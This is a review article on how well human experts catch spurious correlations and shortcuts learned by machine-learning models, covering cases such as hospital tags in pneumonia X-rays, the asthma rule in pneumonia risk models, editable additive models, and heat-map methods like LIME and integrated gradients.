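# How Well Human Experts Catch Errors and Spurious Correlations Learned by Machines

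## Spurious correlations and the two jobs given to experts

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples. Its developers collect many cases with known answers, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled as showing pneumonia or not, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to match those answers as often as possible. Nobody specifies which parts of the image should count. The model may learn some patterns that a specialist would also use and others that just happened to accompany the answer in the collected examples. If it depends on the second kind, it may go wrong on new patients. Hospitals, military organisations and other users often count on their own specialists to notice when a model relies on such patterns and to stop the wrong answers that result.

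In earlier medical software, programmers chose the patterns that the software looked for. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes an aid for reading mammograms that US regulators approved in 1998. It looked for clusters of at least three bright spots and for groups of lines radiating from a common point, and a radiologist could read that description and object to it. Most current systems for medical images are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic and come with no such description. The network in the pneumonia study discussed below had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers.

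### How a model comes to rely on a shortcut

In a common teaching example, a model must tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs by the bird's appearance. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so the background predicts the answer quite well, and models trained on such photographs often use it. They then misclassify a landbird photographed beside a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the example to separate two terms that other writers treat as the same. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the data that predicts the answer but has no meaningful connection to what the model is supposed to judge. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a trained model actually relies on.

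Some spurious correlations are facts about the world, as with ducks and ponds. Others come from how people collected the data. If every waterbird picture came from a photographer who signs the prints, the signature would predict that the picture shows a waterbird, but only in that collection.

Training does nothing to discourage the use of either. It reduces the differences between the model's answers and the labels, and the labels don't indicate what makes a bird a waterbird. A model that gets 95 labels in 100 right by using the background therefore scores the same as one that gets 95 right by using the feet. The background is also often easier to learn than the shape of a bill. According to the survey, the relevant features can be noisier than the spurious ones, in which case the shortcut is the better predictor within the collected data. Very large models can also memorise the few exceptions,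 such as landbirds beside lakes, without learning much about birds.

Developers test a finished model on cases they kept out of training. This is a good way to catch a model that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't catch one that relies on a spurious correlation if the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, because the correlation is present in both.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how large the effect can be. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly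 chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0. The model reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. When the researchers ranked the pooled images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861. The model's own AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the other training hospital. A good part of its pooled score therefore seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart.

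A further experiment strongly supports this reading. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the home test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the home score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures have wide margins of error, but the scores moved the same way in all four unbalanced samples. Choosing between these models by home test score would have meant picking the worst one for Indiana.

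Testing a model on data from other hospitals exposes patterns peculiar to the training hospitals. It can miss patterns that result from medical practice everywhere, such as the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert after diagnosing a collapsed lung.

### Documented cases in medicine

Three cases come up again and again in the literature on experts and shortcuts:

- Pneumonia: Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify which training hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and that pneumonia models exploited the difference between hospitals.
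- Hip fracture: Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, roughly chance, when they tested it on patients matched for personal traits and for hospital variables such as the scanner.
- Melanoma: in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), a classifier approved for the European market went from 17 false alarms on 107 harmless moles to 58 when researchers marked the skin with violet surgical ink.

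The evidence for the ink's effect is direct, since the researchers photographed the same moles with and without it. They explain the effect more tentatively, suggesting that melanomas in the training photographs may have had such marks unusually often.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites the hip-fracture model as one that relied on scanner type, but the scanner was only one of the variables involved. Matching patients by age and sex left the model's AUC at 0.76. Matching them by all the patient traits on file, including pain and a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67, and it fell to chance only when hospital variables were added. When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar check on another group's hip-fracture model, with fewer variables available for matching, its AUC stayed at 0.99.

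### Systematic faults, random mistakes and the two jobs

A shortcut causes systematic errors, so a person who compares enough of them can in principle see what they have in common. Someone who sees a classifier label one harmless mole a melanoma may attribute the error to chance, but after seeing several dozen such errors, all with violet ink in the frame, they may suspect that the classifier relies on the ink.

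Random mistakes have no common feature to look for. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, attribute them to noise and recording errors in medical data, and expect some to remain in any model. They say random errors are much harder to spot, and will probably go unnoticed when the physician has made the same mistake as the tool. A reviewer can recognise a random mistake only from the case itself, for instance by seeing a fracture line in an image that the model has scored as normal. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make the stronger claim that people cannot tell random errors from correct advice at all. They reason that if every error were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the model, whichever is right more often. Their claim holds for a reviewer who has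 only the model's answer and its track record, but it seems too strong for a radiologist, who can read the X-ray independently.

Organisations therefore give experts two different jobs. In a *model audit*, an expert inspects what a model has learned in general, usually before anyone puts it to use. The expert looks at how the model behaves over many cases. If the model's rules are legible, the expert can read them and might find one under which asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of dying. For a neural network, the expert is more likely to see heat maps (pictures marking the parts of an input that most affected the output) or accuracy figures for separate groups of patients. The expert has to decide whether the model's general behaviour makes sense, and no particular patient's treatment immediately depends on the answer.

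A *case review* is a person's check of a single output before anyone acts on it. A radiologist, for example, looks at one X-ray, the patient's file and the model's answer, perhaps with a probability and a heat map, and decides whether the answer is right. Amann and colleagues point out that physicians will rarely have time to work out in depth why they and the system disagree.

Skill at one job does not guarantee success at the other. At the hospital where a model was trained, a shortcut produces right answers most of the time, so a case reviewer there may see little to correct. An auditor can rule out every known shortcut and still be unable to predict the model's random mistakes on individual patients. Using case-level material for an audit also causes problems. DeGrave notes that an explanation of one image gives limited information about a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, but several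 groups that built COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays published between one and three heat maps as part of their evaluation.

### Why it takes field knowledge to call a correlation spurious

Statistics alone cannot separate spurious correlations from sound ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and that whether it is depends on the task. When the task is to classify birds by habitat, for example, the bird's shape is a distraction from the relevant feature, which is the water in the background.

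Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a patient's age from the bones in a hand X-ray that also shows a hospital tag. If all the young children in the data came from one hospital, the tag would predict age. They write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to judge that such a signal is spurious. Most people would guess correctly about a printed tag, but recognizing other patterns takes knowledge of how a hospital runs, including which patients go to which department. A network that Zech and colleagues trained could separate Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the scanner was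 correlated with the disease.

Even experts disagree about whether some correlations are spurious. Older people break their hips more often, so a model that infers age from the look of the bones and raises the fracture score accordingly is using a medically real association, and one could argue that this is not a shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues worry about it anyway, because a radiologist who already knows the patient's age may count it twice. They simulated such a radiologist by combining the image model's output with the patient data as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the case suggests that whether to object to a pattern depends partly on what the radiologist wants from the model, which is again for the specialist to decide.

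Field knowledge helps an expert judge a pattern once somebody has pointed it out, but noticing the pattern is harder. In the images that Zech and colleagues sampled from one hospital, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image, on average. Most of those regions contain no token or lettering that a radiologist would notice. The researchers discovered the reversed emergency images only when they looked through the pictures by hand.

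### How researchers score a reviewer

Four measures describe how well a person reviews a model's outputs. Suppose a radiologist checks 100 X-rays for fractures. For each X-ray, the radiologist answers yes or no alone, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final answer. The counts in this example are invented.

| Model's answer | Radiologist's first answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
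|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 1 | 7 |

- The detection rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The model is wrong 20 times and the final answer is right in 10 of those cases, which gives 50%.
- The false override rate is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
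- Adoption of correct advice covers the cases where the expert was wrong at first and the model right. It is the share in which the expert switched to the right answer: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- Resistance to wrong advice covers the cases where the expert was right at first and the model wrong. It is the share in which the expert kept the right answer: 9 of 12, or 75%.

The detection rate means little without the false override rate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) express final accuracy as the model's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person corrects the model, minus the share in which the person wrongly overrides a correct output. In 100 cases, this radiologist corrects ten of the model's 20 errors but wrongly overrides ten correct outputs, so final accuracy is 80%, the same as the model's alone.

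Adoption and resistance come from Schemmer and colleagues, who call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, respectively, and who wanted to know how a wrong final answer came about. Of the ten model errors that got past this radiologist, seven were cases the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. In the other three, the radiologist gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, which Schemmer and colleagues consider ethically very different. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In their experiment, online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, they resisted wrong advice 72% of the time but adopted correct advice only 30% of the time.

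Those three displaced answers suggest *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research. The bias produces errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to clinical work.

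Researchers can measure adoption and resistance only if the expert first answers without the model. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions do not include this step, and that people may stick to their first answer. When the expert sees the model's output from the start, researchers can calculate only the detection rate and the false override rate.

A larger difficulty is that most participants in these experiments are not experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The participants in 20 of them were novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers, so there is much less evidence about trained specialists than the size of this literature suggests.

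## Reading a model whose rules are visible

A model is easiest to audit when it consists of rules or curves that a specialist can read. The best-known fault found this way concerns pneumonia patients who also have asthma.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a single weight. The project also tested a method that produces if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

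The pattern in the data was real, though a physician would find it backwards. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model was supposed to estimate a patient's risk before treatment, so for that purpose the correlation was spurious. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care to survive.

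The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar faults they contained. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could change.

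### One curve per variable

Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia data two decades later with a *generalized additive model*. Such a model works out a separate score for each variable and adds the scores together:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age. Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that gives a score for every value of that fact, and b is a constant. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−sum) turns it into a probability. Because each curve depends on only one variable, a specialist can view it as a graph and change it without altering the others.

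The following example uses invented numbers.

| Part of the model | Score | Running total | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Age 84 | +0.3 | −1.9 | 13% |
| High blood urea | +0.5 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Fast breathing | +0.4 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Asthma | −0.4 | −1.4 | 20% |

If the hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is 25% or more, it sends this patient home because of the asthma term. Setting the term to zero returns the predicted risk to 27%. A physician who thinks asthma increases the danger could change the term to +0.4, which gives 35%.

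The 2015 model had 46 single-variable terms and ten that combined two variables each. It found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend checking this before anyone edits the terms. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Normal rates had apparently been recorded as zero.

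The model was readable and still at least as accurate as a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the random forest. But Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal. Adding or removing a variable and retraining the model changes the curves for correlated variables, so a sensible-looking curve may partly reflect something missing from the data.

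### Asking experts before they see the answer

An expert who looks at a finished curve may well think of a reason for its shape, whether or not the reason is true. It therefore seems better to collect the expert's own estimate first. A full audit of a readable model would go roughly as follows:

1. Describe to the experts the group of patients that each rule or section of a curve covers, without revealing the risk found in the data.
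2. Ask them to estimate that group's risk.
3. Rank the rules by the gap between the experts' estimates and the data.
4. Investigate the largest gaps, if necessary with the people who collected the data.
5. Edit the model, or correct the data and retrain.

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, came close to this. They ran an algorithm on 24,508 intensive-care cases from a Boston hospital, and it produced 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule defined a group of patients by a few conditions, such as a range of ages and a range of heart rates. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated each group's risk against that of all patients, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". Each clinician took 41 minutes on average.

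The clinicians' average ratings mostly rose with the actual death rates. Some rules ranked very differently on the two measures, by as many as 49 places out of 126, and these led the researchers to two faults in the data.

One involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Clinicians rated a group of patients with very low scores as high-risk, but relatively few of them had died. The database recorded the lowest possible score for intubated patients (those with a breathing tube), whose responsiveness staff could not assess. Among patients with scores below 8, mortality was 28% for those without a tube and 19% for those with one.

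The other fault involved a ratio that measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Clinicians expected patients with a high ratio to do well, but more of them died than expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, almost none of whom were intubated, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. About 60% of the patients with a real measurement were intubated. The model was therefore using the ratio partly as a sign of intubation, which the dataset did not record. The clinicians' ratings revealed this problem, but Gennatas and colleagues credit earlier work by Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan for the point that the missing values were not random.

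In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients whose condition was otherwise fairly good, and they underestimated the danger of high blood urea and bilirubin. A large gap between clinicians' judgment and the data is a reason to investigate, but the data may turn out to be right.

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether dropping the most disputed rules improved the model. It made the model worse on held-out cases from the original data, but better on a later version of the database, in which some variables had been recoded, and on patients treated in the following years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement lowered performance again. This fits what the pneumonia X-ray studies found about test scores on data from the same source as the training data. A team that tunes its model on such data will see no benefit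 from the experts' advice and will probably discard it. However, all the patients came from one hospital, so the study does not show that the advice helps a model work elsewhere.

### Editing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills edit a generalized additive model. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it, makes it rise steadily or deletes its effect. The tool recalculates accuracy after every edit, shows which kinds of patient the edit affects, and keeps a history so that others can review or undo the changes.

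A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The physician smoothed out a peak in the temperature curve at about 96°F that made no physiological sense. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that a very sick child with a temperature in that range might not trigger an alarm. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and often measurement errors, but the physician raised their risk score anyway, since a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case.

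The team also edited the pneumonia model to remove the asthma effect and raise the predicted risk for patients over 100, whom the model had scored like people 30 years younger. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. A small loss like this is weak evidence against an edit, because the tool measured it on patients from the training data.

An odd shape, such as a jump in risk, may be real if doctors start a treatment at a round-number threshold. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses additive models to look for such jumps, because smoothing them away would hide a problem with the care.

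Editors can also disagree. When Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try the tool on a loan model, five thought it made sense that applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse, since they may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt". A third data scientist wanted to ask a finance expert first. Another worry was that anyone could add any relationship they liked to the model.

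Users can also change a curve without redrawing it by hand. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing variable that is closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, which would then probably learn that asthma itself raises risk. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023), a user asks for a certain shape of curve, such as one that only rises, and an algorithm looks for a model with that shape of curve that still fits the data. In the paper's examples, the other curves changed only slightly.

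*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the developer agreed on grounds for excluding curves, then inspected each curve and removed the problematic ones before settling on a final version. That version used 67 variables and had an AUC of 0.680, against 0.665 for boosted trees, a standard black-box method. The two models also performed similarly on data from a Boston hospital, but the researchers retrained both there, so this tested the choice of variables more than the finished model.

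These studies show that experts can find real faults by reading a model. They don't provide a detection rate, because none of the teams planted known faults and counted how many the experts found.

### Rudin's case for readable models only

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants organisations to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model will do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin objects to the common practice of training a black box and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. Unless the simpler model matches the black box perfectly, in which case nobody needs the black box, it is wrong for some cases and the user can't tell which ones.

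Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. A judge can check the three rules and see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge.

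Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it almost equally well. If these models are numerous and varied, at least one of them is probably readable. A good readable model is therefore plausible in many fields but not guaranteed in any particular one, and Rudin acknowledges that finding it can take a lot of computation and expert time.

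Rudin's main policy proposal is to forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

For tabular medical data, the evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin. Besides the pneumonia and readmission studies, that evidence includes *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, in which Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model on data from a trial of stroke patients. The two readable kinds had an AUC of 0.794, and the boosted trees and neural networks had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.792.

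The same study weakens the claim that black boxes are too opaque to audit. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, for instance by reversing the effect of an established risk factor, much like the asthma rule. They then gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, a tool that returned predictions for any invented patients it submitted. In these tests it had no access to the models' internals, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A simple script found all 24 flaws, although its authors knew which kinds to look for.

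The language model produced many other reports. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something present in the model but too small to meet the researchers' threshold, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not there. A specialist would still have to sort through the list. The planted flaws were also fairly large, and the models had only 25 inputs, all with clinical names. Within those limits, it seems that a hospital can now learn a good deal about this kind of black box through queries alone, which makes the case for an outright ban less pressing than it was in 2018.

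### Visible rules during case review

Rudin's argument also assumes that people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 online participants, who were not recruited for expertise. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

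The important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula predicted far too high a price. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who could not, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a more complex black box.

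The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Two further results fit this explanation. When participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, the groups did not differ significantly. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms also removed the difference.

It is uncertain how far this applies to specialists. A radiologist or an intensive-care physician might recognise a strange case immediately, whether or not they can see the formula. But a clinical model can have dozens of curves, which is much more to look at than two coefficients.

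The experiments tested case review, so they provide little evidence against using readable models in an audit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trick apartment by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to look for a weakness and didn't have to price a particular apartment. It may be sensible to give auditors the full model and show case reviewers less of it. The researchers suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it.

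### Long models, images and text

Even an additive model becomes hard to audit when it has too many terms. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms. They could not review it the way they had reviewed the pneumonia model, so they looked at the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. That can help a doctor with one of those patients, but it could easily miss a bad rule that affects others. Hegselmann and colleagues started with 1,423 candidate variables and had to use an algorithm to cut the model to at most 100 curves before the physicians saw it.

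Images are a harder problem. A curve for the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist, since the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and the background in another. The 2015 pneumonia model included chest X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lungs, but only as variables already in the patient's record. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the accuracy gap between additive models and black boxes as "extremely large" for image and language tasks in general.

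Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and proposes a different kind of readable model, the prototype network. During training, the network picks out parts of the pictures as typical of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by how closely its parts resemble those prototypes. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from.

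If a pneumonia prototype showed the corner of an X-ray with a hospital's metal token in it, a radiologist could spot the shortcut at once. A prototype showing ordinary lung tissue would be harder to judge, because the radiologist could not tell from the image alone whether the network was matching signs of disease or the texture that a certain scanner leaves on the image.

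## Heat maps, concept scores and training examples

A prototype network is readable only because its developers designed it that way. Auditors more often receive an ordinary, already-trained network and have to work with explanations produced afterwards. The common kinds are heat maps, scores for named concepts, and lists of the training examples that mattered most.

To see how they differ, suppose the model that estimates age from the bones in a hand X-ray has learned to treat one hospital's tag as a sign that a child has not reached puberty.

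### How each kind of explanation is made

A heat map explains one of the model's outputs for one image. One way to make it is to hide parts of the image and see how that output changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image with different patches hidden, and run the model on each copy.
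3. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more.
4. Keep the few patches with the largest weights and highlight those that pushed the output toward the class in question.

The same procedure works on text, with words in place of patches.

Other heat maps use calculus. A program can compute how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, which is the gradient ∂F/∂x. SmoothGrad averages this over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients compares the image with a blank one. It averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from the blank to the real picture, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two:

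score of pixel i = (xᵢ − blankᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the way

If the bone model relied on the tag, the heat map would highlight the tag and leave the finger joints fairly dark. The reviewer would see this pattern only in images with a tag, and only when the map explained the "before puberty" output.

Concept scores describe a model's behaviour over many images. In the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the reviewer collects one set of images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and another set that do not. A program records the network's internal state, a list of numbers, for each image and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, that represents the concept. For an image with internal state h, the sensitivity of the "before puberty" score F to the concept is the dot product ∇F(h) · v.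 A positive value means that making the internal state more tag-like raises the score.

For the faulty bone model, a chart of concept scores would have a high bar for the tag, next to bars for anatomical concepts such as the wrist, but only if someone had thought to collect tagged images. The method also assumes that a single direction can represent a concept, and DeGrave decided against using it partly because of doubts about that assumption.

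Training-example rankings start from one test image. For each training image, a program estimates how much the model's error on the test image would change if that training image had counted slightly more. The usual estimate is called an influence function:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

L is the model's error on an image, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's adjustable numbers, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final model. In a big network, H is too large to handle directly, so researchers approximate it. Given a tagged test image, the reviewer of the faulty bone model would get a list of tagged training images. These images would also all show young children's hands, as they should with a sound model, so the reviewer could easily overlook the tags.

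### Wolves in snow and COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same images with LIME explanations.

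| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, and some students might have worked out the role of snow on a second look. Both errors pointed to snow, which anyone can recognise, and almost half of the students had already mentioned it.

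The same researchers found that explanations also helped people judge text classifiers. A classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts, but it relied on header words such as "Posting". Its accuracy was 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the held-out posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%). Online workers who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at choosing the one that worked better on the websites, although the other scored higher on the usual held-out test.

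During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups often took their positive and negative images from separate sources. Any consistent difference between the sources would then predict the disease perfectly.

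They built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, which came from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the National Institutes of Health. For a second dataset they took both kinds of image from one region of Spain. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on both. DeGrave gives these AUCs:

| Training data | Held-out images, same sources | Images from the other dataset |
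|---|---|---|
| Journal figures, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Random guessing gives 0.5, so the first network's advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The drop in the second row was less expected, because the researchers had thought images from a single region would offer fewer shortcuts.

The heat maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes marked the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would be, but they often marked the letters technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right, and arrows left over from journal figures. They also marked the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the marks in these last three areas to differences in how the patients were positioned.

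The researchers checked the maps by editing images. When they moved a left-right marker from a positive image onto a negative one, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that the marker changes the model's answer.

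DeGrave cropped the text marker out of the images and retrained the network, but it did no better on outside data. This is probably because the images contained many redundant shortcuts and the network switched to others. So when a heat map highlights a hospital tag, the network may still have other faults.

### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

In both cases, the researchers either planted the fault or had good reason to expect it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to predict bone maturity from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photographs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

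The researchers made sure that each faulty network relied on the planted signal by adding it to images the network had put in other classes. At least 85% of these images had to switch to the marked class. For a sound network, fewer than 10% could switch, whichever signal was added. The researchers therefore knew the right explanation in advance and could compare the heat maps with an ideal one that marked only the signal. They used a measure of visual similarity on which random images score near 0 and identical images score 1. The ranges below cover four ways of making a heat map.

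| Images | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network used it. For the dog photographs, the faulty network's maps were nearly impossible to tell apart from the sound network's. With the plain gradient method, the sound network's maps resembled the "tag only" ideal slightly more (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). A reviewer who saw a bright tag could easily reject a sound model.

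The blur hardly appeared on the maps. Ribeiro and colleagues had described a similar limit for LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no patch explains the label, because the color is everywhere. This matters for medicine because the texture a scanner leaves also covers the whole image.

Adebayo and colleagues then made maps from images without the planted signal, which is what a reviewer would see if tagged images were rare. They concluded that nobody would notice the tag or the stripes from these maps. For most methods, the faulty network's maps differed considerably from the sound network's, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 in the tag experiment. But an auditor normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with, and couldn't tell from a slightly unusual map of an untagged hand that the problem is a tag.

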